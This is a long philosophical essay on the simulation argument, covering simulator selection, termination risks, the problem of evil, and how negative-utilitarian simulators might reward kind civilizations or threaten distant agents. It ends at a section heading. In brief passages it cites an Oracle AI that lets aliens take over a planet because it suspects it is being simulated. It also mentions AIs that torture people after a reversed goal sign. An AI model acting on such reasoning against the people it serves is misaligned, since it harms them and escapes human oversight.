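The 55% figure is most useful to people who can't yet tell how their world will turn out. If simulators copy only histories that end well, and the early centuries look the same in all histories, people living in those centuries should raise their credence in a good ending from 10% to 55%. Bostrom finds similar comfort in his own argument, writing that we may hope we are in a simulation because that would make it less likely that nearly every civilization dies out before it matures. The comfort disappears if simulators usually stop a world before it matures.

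Seeing a cruel world is weaker evidence about whether such simulators exist. Suppose someone initially gives them a 10% chance of existing, then sees that her world is cruel. There are 90 cruel worlds with or without the simulators, so under SIA her credence stays at 10%. Under SSA, with everyone in her reference class, it falls to about 5%, because people in cruel worlds make up 90% of the population if the simulators don't exist and only 45% if they do.

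It is also hard to say what counts as kind. Carlsmith imagines a government which decrees that all simulated humans must be far happier than any existing human. Its citizens aren't nearly that happy, which seems to prove that they aren't simulated, but they could be the happy copies made by an even more miserable population. To judge how likely this is, they would need a view about how happy people tend to be across all possible worlds, and Carlsmith expects that to be messy. So a person who sees a great deal of suffering can't be sure that her world is bad by the simulators' standard.

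### When selection gives a reason to be kind

None of these inferences requires anyone to behave differently. For selection to change behaviour, a civilization has to want what the simulators provide.

Suppose that a civilization must give up 5 units of whatever it values to be kind, and that simulators, if they exist, run ten copies of each kind world. A civilization that cares only about its own history gains nothing from the copies, so it has no reason to be kind. One that values each additional copy of itself at 1 unit should be kind if it thinks the simulators are more than 50% likely to exist. The same is true of a civilization that doesn't value the copies themselves but does value what their inhabitants receive, if that is worth 1 unit per copy.

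A selfish civilization may have another reason to be kind, because it may itself be a copy. If the simulators watch how it behaves and reward kindness at the end, being kind benefits it in the ordinary causal way. If they only copy finished histories without rewarding anyone, an evidential decision theorist would still take her civilization's kindness as evidence that it is a copy. But she would welcome this news only if copies are better off than originals, and copies would be worse off if simulators tended to switch them off early.

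The effect on behaviour is also smaller than you would expect from the number of copies. In the example, 10 of the 100 base worlds would have been kind anyway. If the prospect of copies makes another 5 kind, the simulators run 150 copies but add only 5 kind base worlds. The 100 copies of the 10 that would have been kind anyway affect what people should believe, but not how anyone behaves.

### What simulators might want

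The strictest selection would be to simulate nobody like us. Bostrom considers whether the suffering of people inside ancestor simulations, which recreate the mental history of a civilization's forebears, might lead all advanced civilizations to accept an ethical ban on running them. He isn't convinced, because it is not clear to us that creating a human race is immoral, and we tend to regard the existence of our own as a great good.

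Moral agreement would not be enough, because each civilization would also have to stop its dissenters. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. If only one mature civilization in a million allowed such simulations, and each of those civilizations ran a billion, there would still be an average of a thousand simulated histories per mature civilization. Gentler forms of selection face the same problem, since a few unscrupulous simulators could run far more simulations than many kind ones.

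Bostrom also suggests that mature civilizations might lose interest in simulating their ancestors. They may be too intelligent to learn anything from it, and stimulating the brain's reward centres directly may be a more efficient source of pleasure than simulating history for fun.

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) guesses at simulators' motives from why people make simulations today. He expects some simulations to be for research, but thinks that perhaps the vast majority of historical ones will be for entertainment. For example, someone might want to play a famous actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation might cover one building for one night, and end early if the player got bored. A simulated person who wanted to go on living should then make sure that everyone had a good time and nobody left.

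Nobody knows whether she is at such a party, but Hanson thinks the various possibilities favor, on average, the same behavior. He argues that if you may be in a simulation, you should live more for today, try to take part in pivotal events, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around you happy. If the simulators like to play a "moral God", you should work out what morals people willing to play God would have and live a life they would praise, though Hanson doubts that they would emphasize humility much.

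Very little of this favours kindness. Hanson's list of ways to be entertaining includes being violent and outrageous as well as heroic. He also concludes that a person who may be simulated should care less about others, because people far from her may be crude stand-ins and the future may never arrive. He suggests that martyrdom could be worthwhile, since a compelling story might lead other descendants to simulate the martyr too. That would appeal only to someone who would consider it a benefit to have her life, including the martyrdom, simulated again.

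Bostrom describes a more hopeful possibility, which he calls a "truly virtuous circle". Simulators may themselves live in a simulation, and even an unsimulated base civilization cannot rule this out, so everyone has to consider that somebody may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. This gives the base civilization a reason to behave well, which makes it more likely to treat the people it simulates morally. Those people then have a stronger reason to behave well themselves.

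The circle depends on simulators rewarding good behaviour more often than they reward anything else. Suppose that a civilization loses 2 units of welfare by being kind and has an even chance of being simulated. If 20% of simulators give kind civilizations a reward of 30 units, kindness brings in an average of 0.5 × 0.2 × 30 = 3 units, which is more than the 2 lost. If another 10% give the same reward for cruelty, the advantage of being kind falls to 1.5 units, which is less than the 2 lost. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom gives such considerations little weight. He thinks Hanson's points may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly cancel them. In his view, people who live in a simulation should, to a first approximation, do what they would do otherwise.

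### Do interesting lives suggest a simulation?

If simulators choose people by how interesting they are, someone with a remarkable life might suspect that she was chosen. Bostrom thinks this suspicion may have some merit, though he calls the reasoning murky. Simulators may care more about world-historical figures than about average people. They could simulate a few such figures in full and everyone else as simpler imitations that aren't conscious. Famous people would then have a disproportionate share of human experience, which would give them an additional reason to think they are in a simulation.

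Carlsmith doubts that the additional reason matters much, and compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Suppose each man thinks there is a 60% chance that something prevents anyone from running large numbers of simulations. If nothing does, both believe there are 1,000 simulations of the whole of history for every real one, and a billion more that feature only Trump. The janitor's credence in being simulated is then 40% × 1,000/1,001, or 39.96%, and Trump's is 40.00%. The billion extra simulations make little difference because the simulations of the whole of history already make both men almost certain that they are simulated if anybody is.

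Fame would matter more if simulators rarely ran whole histories. With one simulated history for every ten real ones, the janitor's credence would drop below 4%, while Trump's would stay at about 40%. Bostrom's suggestion therefore works only if simulators are interested in almost nobody except celebrities. Carlsmith also suspects that the idea appeals partly to vanity, since it makes the world a story with oneself near the centre.

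### Why simulators might stop a world

Simulators may also end worlds for reasons unrelated to the inhabitants' morals. The philosopher Preston Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that a simulated civilization may endanger itself by running ancestor simulations of its own. All the computing in a simulation ultimately takes place on a computer in the base world. If simulated people start simulations, and the people in those do the same, the demand on that computer could grow without limit. Programmers today usually shut down a program that behaves this way.

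The simulators could instead prevent the problem with a small change, such as altering the laws of physics so that the simulated computers fail, or removing people's wish to build them. But Greene points out that this could ruin the simulation for research. Someone studying what caused the First World War has to run a very large number of histories with slightly different starting points and look for trends, and those histories are useless if their people and physics are unrealistic. Someone who wants to experience the war needs only one or a few simulations. Greene thinks we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment, so we should take the possibility of a shutdown seriously.

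He illustrates the resulting dilemma with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Simulated Margarets who decide not to run it live out a natural lifespan. If she decides to run the program, the original Margaret probably did too, so she is almost certainly simulated and about to die. If she decides not to, the original probably didn't either, in which case there are no simulations for her to be in.

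An evidential decision theorist in her position would not run the program. A causal decision theorist may be unable to settle on either option. While she expects not to run it, she thinks she is the original and sees no danger in running it, but once she expects to run it, she thinks she is a copy and that running it would kill her.

Greene also worries about experiments that would test whether our world is a simulation, such as one that physicists proposed in 2012. If people learned that they were simulated, their history would diverge from that of any base world, and the researchers running the simulation might have no further use for it. *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) responds to a version of this worry that appeared in the *New York Times*. It argues that it would be odd for beings who can create universes not to react to a warning that a major newspaper had printed years in advance.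 It also argues that simulators with thousands or millions of worlds would have seen people in many of them examine the cosmic background radiation, and would probably not destroy every such world at that stage.

Bostrom agrees that simulators could easily fake the results of an experiment, though he would still advise against running one that might work. He thinks philosophical argument is safe, because people in base worlds produce the same arguments. These replies do less to address the danger from nested simulations, which use real resources whether or not anybody notices them. But simulators who cared about the people inside could end a civilization that used a lot of resources without killing its members, by moving them somewhere that took fewer resources to run.

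### Simulations with an afterlife

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) lists simulations of this sort as a separate type. When a character dies in one, her creators move her to another simulation. They do this for purely moral reasons, since she never existed in any base world and they are not bringing anyone back.

Some people have proposed that humanity should build such simulations partly to improve its own prospects of an afterlife. Their argument runs as follows:

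1. Humanity will one day simulate a great many people at our stage of history, who won't be able to tell that they are simulated.
2. It will give each of them a long and happy afterlife.
3. Most people in our position therefore live in simulations of this kind.
4. So we can probably expect an afterlife ourselves.

If there were 1,000 such simulations for each real history, 1,000 out of every 1,001 people like us would have an afterlife. We don't know that humanity will build them, but each step towards doing so makes the premises more likely. One version of the proposal assumes that armies and investors will want accurate simulations of human behaviour to make predictions. These would have to include crime and disease, and an afterlife might be the only way to compensate the simulated people.

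If someone created our world, they have already decided whether to provide an afterlife, so a causal decision theorist can't improve her own chance of one by working to provide afterlives for others. To her, the proposal looks like giving up smoking to avoid having had the lesion. Its supporters can reply that the simulators, if they resemble us, once faced the same choice and reasoned in much the same way, which makes the case more like the twins' dilemma. An altruist has a reason to provide afterlives whichever side is right, because other people will enjoy them.

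One objection is that if the hypothesis were true, we shouldn't expect to find ourselves on Earth. If an 80-year life is followed by 10,000 years in paradise, more than 99% of conscious moments are in paradise. Under SSA, if the reference class includes all those moments, our being on Earth counts against the hypothesis by a factor of 126. Under SIA, it doesn't, because only moments with exactly our evidence matter.

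The plan also faces Greene's problem. Starting the simulations would be the best evidence yet that we live in one, but it might also prompt our simulators to shut ours down. The two effects partly offset each other, because a shutdown is less alarming to someone who expects an afterlife.

*Back to the Future* extends the idea to people who are suffering now or suffered in the past. It assumes that a copy of a person is as much that person as the original is. A benevolent simulator could then make many copies of someone in agony, each beginning at her next moment but with the pain gone. With 99 such copies and one original, she should be 99% confident that her pain will stop. The original still suffers, so total suffering hasn't changed. The argument won't comfort anyone who thinks a copy of her would be a different person.

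### The problem of evil

If kind simulators made our world, their kindness is hard to reconcile with how much suffering it contains. Theologians have long faced the same problem about God, and since Leibniz they have called an answer to it a theodicy. *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Facal, 2024) argues that the suffering we see makes it less likely that we are in a simulation, because people have extended moral concern to more and more beings over time, and future simulators would most probably extend it to the people they simulate.

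How much the world's suffering lowers the probability that we are in a simulation depends on how common kind simulators are. Suppose someone starts out 90% confident that she is in a simulation. She thinks half of all simulated people have kind simulators, who would never run a world like ours, while the other simulators copy base worlds at random. After taking the world's suffering into account, she should still be about 82% confident. If she instead thinks 99% of simulated people have kind simulators, her confidence should fall to about 8%. The problem of evil is therefore a serious objection to the simulation hypothesis only if nearly all simulated people have kind simulators.

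In *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, Gualeni (2021) supposes that a technologically mature civilization is also likely to be morally mature, and would feel bound to respect the interests of any being capable of having them. He sets aside evil or deranged creators as philosophically uninteresting and looks for circumstances in which good creators could have made our world.

Perhaps the creators couldn't foresee or control what would happen. They may not have expected beings like us to develop, and once we had, switching us off might have seemed to them like genocide. They may also have computed our entire history at once, as a single timeless object, so they couldn't inspect any of it until it was all complete. Gualeni thinks such creators would have two possible excuses. Ours may be the first simulation in which morally relevant beings appeared, and what the creators learned from it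 may stop them from making another. Or they may have known the risk and judged that the knowledge they gained would do more good than our suffering did harm. He compares this to how people justify animal experiments.

If the creators have complete control, Gualeni finds only one excuse for our suffering: they forgot about us. Otherwise they could have edited the suffering out, or rewound the simulation to a time before life began. This probably wouldn't help, because running the simulation up to that point has already produced the pain, and deleting the record doesn't undo it. Bostrom once suggested, as a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil, that all our memories of suffering are false, but he added that a person can take this seriously only while she isn't suffering. If editing can't undo pain, even all-powerful creators have to prevent it by predicting which worlds will be painful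 and not starting them.

The excuse that ours is the first simulation of its kind also weakens the case for thinking that we are in one, which depends on there being many simulations. If every civilization runs one painful simulation, is horrified, and stops, there is at most one simulated history for each real one, and our credence in being simulated shouldn't exceed 50%. If only one civilization in a hundred runs such a simulation, our credence should be about 1%. The excuse that the creators forgot us weakens the case in a similar way, unless forgotten simulations are very common. Only the appeal to useful knowledge is compatible with large numbers of worlds like ours, and it requires creators willing to make billions of people suffer for the benefit of others.

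Some philosophers have instead used the idea of simulators to defend God. Dainton (2018), in *Natural evil*, proposes that advanced civilizations that create worlds like ours may be responsible for earthquakes and diseases. As Bostrom explains the idea, free beings would then have chosen to cause these evils, and the base reality that God created might contain no natural evil. This moves the blame from God to the simulators and makes it even harder to believe that they are kind.

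Whether our world is evidence against kind simulators also depends on what they consider kind. Classical utilitarians might run our world if they thought its happiness outweighed its suffering, though that wouldn't explain why they didn't use the same computing power for a happier one. Simulators who gave absolute priority to reducing suffering would run it only if doing so prevented more suffering elsewhere than it caused.

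## How negative utilitarians could gain influence by choosing what to simulate

Negative utilitarians would not normally want to simulate other worlds, because even a very happy world usually contains some suffering. They might make an exception if civilizations elsewhere became kinder in the hope of being simulated. Simulating a few kind worlds could then prevent more suffering than it caused.

### The argument step by step

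Nobody appears to have published this argument as a whole, but one can reconstruct it from published parts. Bostrom's "virtuous circle" contributes the idea that simulators' moral preferences could influence people who aren't in a simulation. In *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, simulators test how strong agents treat weak ones, so a strong agent who can't rule out such a test has a reason to protect the weak. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* discusses simulations whose purpose is to influence decision-makers in other universes. For a negative utilitarian, the parts combine as follows:

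1. There are other worlds whose civilizations could greatly reduce suffering if they chose to.
2. The simulator wants less suffering everywhere, including in worlds she can't reach.
3. She can predict fairly accurately which worlds will turn out kind, meaning that they contain little suffering.
4. Her policy is to run copies of kind worlds and no others.
5. Civilizations elsewhere can work out that a simulator with this policy may exist.
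6. Some of them want copies of their world to exist, and become kind for that reason.
7. The suffering they avoid is greater than the suffering in all the copies.

If all seven premises are true, the policy reduces suffering in worlds that the simulator will never observe. The worlds in the first premise have to be real, because a merely counterfactual world contains nobody whose suffering she could prevent.

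### What the policy costs the simulator

Let *p* be the chance that a target world turns out kind without the policy, and *p*′ the chance with it. Let *S* be the suffering that the target world avoids by being kind, *n* the number of copies the simulator runs of a kind world, and *c* the suffering in each copy. The policy reduces expected suffering if

(*p*′ − *p*)*S* > *p*′*nc*.

The left side includes only the increase in the chance of kindness, while the right side includes the whole chance, because she has to copy every kind world, even those that would have been kind anyway.

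Suppose the policy raises the chance of kindness from 0.3 to 0.4, perhaps because one civilization in ten finds the argument convincing. A kind world avoids 1,000 units of suffering, and the simulator runs 50 copies with 1 unit in each. The policy then prevents an expected 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units of suffering and adds an expected 0.4 × 50 = 20. If each copy contained 10 units, the policy would add 200 and do more harm than good. The two amounts would be equal at 5 units per copy.

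Three quarters of the simulator's loss comes from copying worlds that would have been kind anyway. She could avoid this loss by copying only the worlds that became kind because of her policy, but then civilizations would do better if they were kind only for a reward. The policy therefore works best where few civilizations would be kind without it. If it raised the chance of kindness from 0.90 to 0.91, for example, she would gain 10 units and lose 45.5.

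She could also reduce the suffering in each copy by leaving people out. In the post about the Solomonoff prior, an AI called an Oracle lets aliens take over a planet because it suspects it is in a simulation meant to influence Oracles in other universes. A poor farmer who is losing his family asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail for that purpose. A negative utilitarian would have good reason to simulate the Oracle and omit the farmer. But if a civilization wants copies so that its people can live again, a copy without most of them is worth much less to it.

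### What the other civilization has to believe

Suppose the target civilization gives up 20 units of what it values by being kind, and each copy is worth 1 unit to it. If the simulator offers 50 copies, the civilization expects to gain by being kind only if it is more than 20/50 = 40% confident that she exists and will keep to her policy. If it also thinks that she would overlook a kind world one time in five, it must be more than 50% confident.

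More copies would lower this threshold, but she can't run as many as she likes. With the chance of kindness rising from 0.3 to 0.4 as before, the copies of a kind world can contain at most 250 units of suffering in total. The table shows what this limit implies for both sides.

| Suffering per copy | Most copies the simulator can run | Confidence the civilization needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 8% |
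| 5 | 50 | 40% |
| 10 | 25 | 80% |
| 12.5 | 20 | 100% |

If each copy contains more than 12.5 units, no number of copies is acceptable to both.

It isn't obvious that anyone would value the copies. In the discussion *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?*, one participant doubts that humanity would value simulations of unconnected copies. Classical utilitarians would value them if the people inside were happy. A civilization of absolute negative utilitarians wouldn't, but it would already be trying to reduce suffering.

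Some people think that many duplicates of a mind matter little more than one. If the target civilization agrees, it will value 50 copies hardly more than one, which is not enough to justify a loss of 20. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, rejects this view and quotes Bostrom's argument against it. If the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere, so if duplicates didn't count, causing pain or pleasure would make no moral difference.

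### Refusing to copy cruel worlds is not a threat

An absolute negative utilitarian would simulate nobody by default. Refusing to copy a cruel world therefore leaves its people no worse off than if she had never tried to influence them. That is the baseline for telling threats from offers, so her refusal isn't a threat. Her influence comes entirely from offering to copy kind worlds.

That makes the policy hard to believe. In the original example, she expects to run 20 copies containing 20 units of suffering, though she cares only about avoiding suffering. By the time she runs them, doing so can't causally affect what the other world does. A causal decision theorist would therefore keep the computers switched off, and civilizations that understood this would expect no copies. She needs an updateless policy, or at least the belief that her choice is evidence about what distant civilizations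 do. She would also have to create people who suffer to keep her promise, whereas Matolcsi's survivors had to give up some planets.

Other negative utilitarians can make the offer more convincingly. One who cares about average suffering has a reason to run very happy worlds anyway, since they lower the average. So does one who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness, if a kind world contains 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. But this second simulator might also want to run a world with 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, which is worth 10 to her. Refusing to run it in order to put pressure on its inhabitants would be a threat, because it would give them less than her baseline.

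The simulator could also threaten to create suffering, for example by simulating the members of cruel civilizations in pain. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong says that a utility has a "negative side" if someone in a causally disconnected place can lower its value. Most civilizations probably have values of this kind, so the threat might frighten them. But whenever the threat failed, she would have to create the suffering she wants to prevent. If 60% of worlds stayed cruel and she punished each with 200 units of suffering, she would create an expected 120 units to prevent 100. A punishment of less than about 167 units could still reduce suffering overall if it worked equally well, but a civilization that knew her values would have good reason to think she was bluffing.

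### Predicting a cruel world may mean creating one

To copy only kind worlds, the simulator has to find out which worlds are kind. It could do this by running a detailed simulation of each one, but the people in the cruel worlds would really suffer. The tests in *Karma Tests* have the same problem, because a strong agent fails by harming the weak agents in the simulation.

In the original example, a kind world contains 1 unit of suffering and a cruel one contains 1,001. Even with the policy in place, there is a 60% chance that the target world is cruel. Simulating it once in full would therefore add about 600 units of suffering in expectation, while the policy prevents only 80. To reduce suffering overall, the simulator would have to recognise a cruel world and stop the simulation before about 13% of that world's suffering had happened.

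She might learn about more than one world from a single run. If 100 real civilizations reason in exactly the same way, she can predict them all from that run and weigh those 600 units against an expected saving of 8,000. This requires the civilizations to match closely in whatever determines how they treat the weak.

She might also predict what a civilization will do without simulating it, by using proofs as *acausal normalcy* suggests. Proofs are promising for an agent that follows a short, known rule, but nobody has shown how to prove that a civilization of billions will be kind. The essay also advises against one-to-one trades and recommends estimating what distant civilizations value overall and producing that, so that many of them reciprocate at once. If the simulator did this by building worlds that were kind whatever their inhabitants decided, she would not risk simulating a cruel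 one, but no civilization would gain copies by choosing kindness.

### Would negative utilitarians have the computing power?

Given these difficulties, a negative utilitarian might decide to simulate nobody. She would then cause no suffering in simulations herself, but simulators who mind suffering less would choose which worlds to simulate, and they might reward something other than kindness.

There may be many more of those simulators. Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, imagines two groups competing to settle space. Both value pleasure, but only one cares about suffering. That group has to spend time and resources working out how to avoid causing it, and may wonder whether to expand at all, while the other group just expands. Buhler concludes that, all else being equal, the civilizations with the most resources will tend to care little about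 suffering, and that agents who gave it even higher priority would do worse still.

The concerned group could try to expand first and think about suffering later. Buhler replies that some precautions can't wait. To avoid a destructive conflict with its rivals, a civilization has to prepare before it meets them. During the expansion, it may also want to use simulations or programs that can suffer. Its values may change along the way, which is more dangerous for a group that has something to fear as well as something to gain. Buhler is deeply uncertain how strong this selection effect is. The effect might be weaker if the concerned group saw the race coming and planned for it.

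Will Aldred, a reader, suggests that groups concerned about suffering might also win by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could stop it, so these groups would control a great deal of space by emptying it. Aldred thinks they might do this only at random, and just often enough to match the share of civilizations with such values.

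Buhler's argument about who settles space doesn't directly concern simulations, but it matters here because a simulator with few resources can run few copies. Suppose everyone knows there is one negative-utilitarian simulator for every 100 target worlds. If her policy raises the number of kind worlds from 30 to 40, it avoids 10,000 units of suffering. Each kind world needs at least 20 copies to make its kindness worthwhile, so she has to run 800. The policy reduces suffering if each copy contains less than 12.5 units, which is the same limit as before. The scarcity of such simulators therefore doesn't make the policy wrong by her standards, but she needs far more computing power to carry it out.

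Doubt about whether the simulator exists is a more serious problem. If civilizations think there is only a 1% chance that any such simulator exists, she has to offer each kind world more than 2,000 copies, and each copy can contain at most an eighth of a unit of suffering. An updateless simulator could accept more suffering per copy if she also counted the suffering that her policy prevents in possible worlds where she was never born.

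### Short simulations and quick relief

Tomasik, a negative utilitarian, asks which good deeds matter most for people who may have many simulated copies. He thinks most simulations are probably short, because the computing power for a single long one could run many short ones. Most copies of a person would then live in worlds that end within decades or centuries. An attempt to improve the distant future matters only in the base world, where there is a distant future. But if someone with 50 copies relieves suffering today, all her copies do the same, so it happens 51 times.

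He estimates how much this changes the comparison. The value of working on the far future, divided by the value of helping soon, is roughly

*TD*/*F*.

*T* is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, since future minds may feel more intensely and be easier to shape. *D* is a discount for the difficulty of reliably affecting the far future. *F* is the fraction of all experience in advanced civilizations' computers that occurs in simulations of planets on the verge of settling space. Tomasik guesses 10,000 for *T*, one in a thousand for *D* and one in a million for *F*, which still makes work on the far future about 10 million times more valuable than work on the present. If nobody ran such simulations, it would be at least 10³¹ times more valuable under the same guesses.

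So the simulation argument removes most of the advantage of far-future work without reversing it. With Tomasik's values for *T* and *D*, far-future work would have ten times the impact of quick relief even if *F* were 1. Quick relief would have more impact only if future minds were less intense than he supposes, or if people today had even less influence over them. Tomasik presents the figures as rough guesses and recommends a mixture of both kinds of work, along with research on the question.

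Short-lived copies would also suit the simulator in the selection argument because they give her less suffering to account for. But a civilization that wants its descendants to live again would presumably value such copies less.

Tomasik also raises what he calls an important and worrying objection. People who want fewer animals to suffer in the wild may try to reduce habitats. If they are in a simulation, their world then takes less computing power to run, and the simulators may use the freed computing power to run more worlds. Suppose simulated Earths contain 10,000 years of animal experience for every year of human experience, and people in all of them reduce the number of wild animals by 90%. If the simulators use all the freed computing power for more Earths, they can run almost ten times as many. For every 10,000 years of animal experience before the change, there will still be 9,991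 afterwards.

The effect is smaller if much of the computing power goes to simulating weather and other things that feel nothing, or if the simulators are scientists who need only a certain number of runs. A negative-utilitarian simulator would not use the computing power saved to simulate more animals in pain. Kindness inside a simulation therefore prevents more suffering if negative utilitarians control the computers.

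### Rescuing people who already suffer

The selection argument is meant to make cruel worlds kind. In *Back to the Future*, Alexey Turchin instead proposes helping people whom cruel worlds have already hurt, by running many copies of their next moment without the pain. He is especially concerned about "s-risks", or risks of astronomical suffering, such as a future AI that tortures people.

The first version of Turchin's proposal, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, began with making 1,000 copies of the moment of agony itself. Each sufferer would then be almost certain that she was in the benevolent simulation and that her pain was about to fade. Turchin acknowledged that this would multiply total suffering by 1,000 but suggested giving less weight to very short pain. One reader thought a method for preventing s-risks had gone terribly wrong if it meant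 simulating huge numbers of people in agony.

Turchin revised the proposal so that the copies begin one moment later, when the pain has stopped or become much weaker. He expects ordinary human pain to vanish at once, but he would let more extreme pain fade gradually so that each copy remained the same person. A negative utilitarian could still find the remaining pain unacceptable. If 1,000 copies each briefly felt 1% of the original pain, their combined pain would be ten times what the original felt in the same length of time.

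The rescuers also wouldn't know who was suffering in worlds they couldn't observe. Turchin proposes generating minds at random until every possible sufferer has been covered, and dividing this enormous task among benevolent AIs in many universes. They might not need 1,000 copies of each person, because with one painless copy at each step, a sufferer's chance of still being in the original world after ten steps would be 1 in 1,024. But a cruel AI could use the same method to draw people back, so the benevolent AIs would need much more computing power than cruel ones.

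Turchin assumes that the rescuing AIs would have about a million times the resources of AIs that want to torture people, because torturing AIs would arise only through rare mistakes, such as a reversed sign in an AI's goal. Buhler's argument casts doubt on how much the rescuers would have. Civilizations that don't care about suffering might control most of the resources, and although they needn't be cruel, they wouldn't join the rescue. Turchin admits that winning a contest against the torturing AIs could take almost everything in the observable universe.

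Several readers objected that the rescue does no good even if it works as planned, because the original suffering has still happened. One could see a benefit only on some kind of average view in which personal identity matters, which they found strange as a moral theory. Another saw no reason to prefer these copies to people who were happy all along. Turchin replied that total utilitarianism takes no account of how long a particular person suffers, and that for that person the rescue would be a real escape. His reply depends on his assumption that a later moment belongs to the same person if it contains the right memories, whatever caused it.

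His second reply was that benevolent AIs could simulate cruel AIs and punish those that tortured anyone, an idea he credits to Rolf Nelson. This might deter real cruel AIs and so reduce the number of moments of suffering, which is what an absolute negative utilitarian wants. But the critic who preferred people who were happy all along thought there were too many possible goals for a general policy of deterrence to make sense, at least without much more theoretical work.

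### Would a negative utilitarian prefer an empty world?

Suppose the simulator keeps her promise and starts 50 copies of a kind world. Each still has some suffering ahead of it, so an absolute negative utilitarian would have a reason to switch them all off painlessly a moment later. Critics have long made a similar objection about the real world, arguing that negative utilitarianism implies that anyone who could kill everybody should do so. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes this as the most common argument against the theory. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the argument in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958.

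Knutsson doesn't deny the implication, but he argues that it gives nobody a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, which he calls traditional utilitarianism, because that theory has implications at least as bad. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings whose total well-being was slightly greater. It can even require killing where negative utilitarianism forbids it. If replacing everyone would add 500 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, the classical total would rise by 400, but a negative utilitarian would count only the extra 100 units of suffering.

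A classical utilitarian might answer that her theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson replies that this means little until someone explains how to count possible situations. He adds that the loss of what exists on Earth would be smaller than people assume, because most sentient beings fare terribly. For example, two experts rated the lives of caged egg-laying hens in America at −8 and −7 on a scale from −10 to 10. Comparing the two theories helps a negative utilitarian respond to a classical one, but not to someone who thinks killing everyone is wrong regardless of its effect on total well-being.

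Ajantaival (2022) separates two questions that people in this dispute tend to conflate. The first is whether an empty world is ideal. If only the bad parts of experience count, no world is better than an empty one, but a world full of completely untroubled people is just as good. The second is whether it would be better to end a world that is slightly worse than these. Ajantaival accepts that it would, in theory, even if the world is full of blissful people and only one of them will ever have a minor problem.

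To make this easier to accept, he proposes a test for bias in favour of the status quo. Anyone unwilling to end such a world should ask whether she would create it if nothing were there. For a consequentialist, the two choices have the same outcome from that moment on. But people who value happy lives for their own sake can say they would gladly create it, so the test won't change their minds.

Ajantaival then raises a similar objection to the view that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. That view implies that it is better to replace an endless, peaceful world with a sufficiently large and blissful one that ends in hell for everybody. Readers who find this replacement worse than a painless end will sympathise with him. Others may take both cases as evidence that neither theory is right.

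Vinding (2022) observes in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* that whether someone should favour larger or smaller future populations can depend on whether they consider the absence of sentient beings bad, neutral or ideal. In the selection argument, the simulator would slightly prefer an empty target world to a kind one, because an empty world would avoid 1,001 units of suffering instead of 1,000 and leave her nothing to copy. But her policy can encourage only kindness and gives no civilization a reason to destroy itself, because no civilization would want copies of an empty world.

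Ajantaival also thinks negative utilitarians should not try to empty the world in practice. They need other people's help to prevent the worst outcomes, and another civilization might use the space humanity left to cause even more suffering. He recommends treating non-violence as absolute for practical purposes. The simulator has a similar reason to leave her copies running. If civilizations elsewhere predict that she will switch the copies off, they gain nothing from her by being kind.

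## Threats against suffering-focused agents, and trade with them

A negative utilitarian who cares about suffering everywhere can be threatened from worlds she will never reach. Anyone there with a large enough computer can create suffering and make it conditional on what she does.

### What a distant agent can take away

In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong claims that an agent is open to extortion only if its utility has a "negative side", which someone in a disconnected place can lower. Other agents can still get a bad deal, but nobody can make them worse off than they were at the start.

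Suppose a distant agent can create up to 100 units of anything, and can also remove whatever his own region contains. What he can offer or threaten depends on what the region would contain if he weren't trying to influence anyone. The table compares an empty region with a mixed one that would contain 20 paperclips, 20 units of happiness and 20 of suffering.

| Target | Empty region: largest offer | Empty region: largest threat | Mixed region: largest offer | Mixed region: largest threat |
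|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Classical utilitarian | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Absolute negative utilitarian | 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

An agent that controls an empty region can offer a paperclip maximiser a lot but has nothing to threaten it with. The same agent has much to threaten an absolute negative utilitarian with, but nothing to offer. If the agent would have made paperclips anyway, however, it can threaten to melt them, so even a paperclip maximiser can be threatened.

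The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. Subtracting a million from a paperclip maximiser's utility in every possible world leaves its preferences unchanged, even if its utility is now negative nearly everywhere. A "negative side" therefore can't mean that utility may fall below zero. Each entry in the table is a difference from the baseline, so adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change it. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) likewise compares bargains between people with different moral views with what would happen without a trade, and doesn't assume that the zero point means anything. Armstrong's claim still holds, but whether a utility has a negative side depends on who is making the threat and what they would otherwise have done.

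Changing the level at which a life counts as neither good nor bad changes which worlds an agent prefers, so that level is not arbitrary in this way. Suppose a classical utilitarian values certain lives at 3 each, so that creating them does her a favour. If she raised the neutral level by 5, each of those lives would count as −2, and someone could threaten to create billions of them. An agent who cares about average happiness can be made worse off even if nobody suffers, since a distant agent can lower the average by creating mediocre lives. Armstrong thinks such agents are almost impossible to trade with, because extra copies of what they want can do harm.

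### Why suffering may be cheap to threaten

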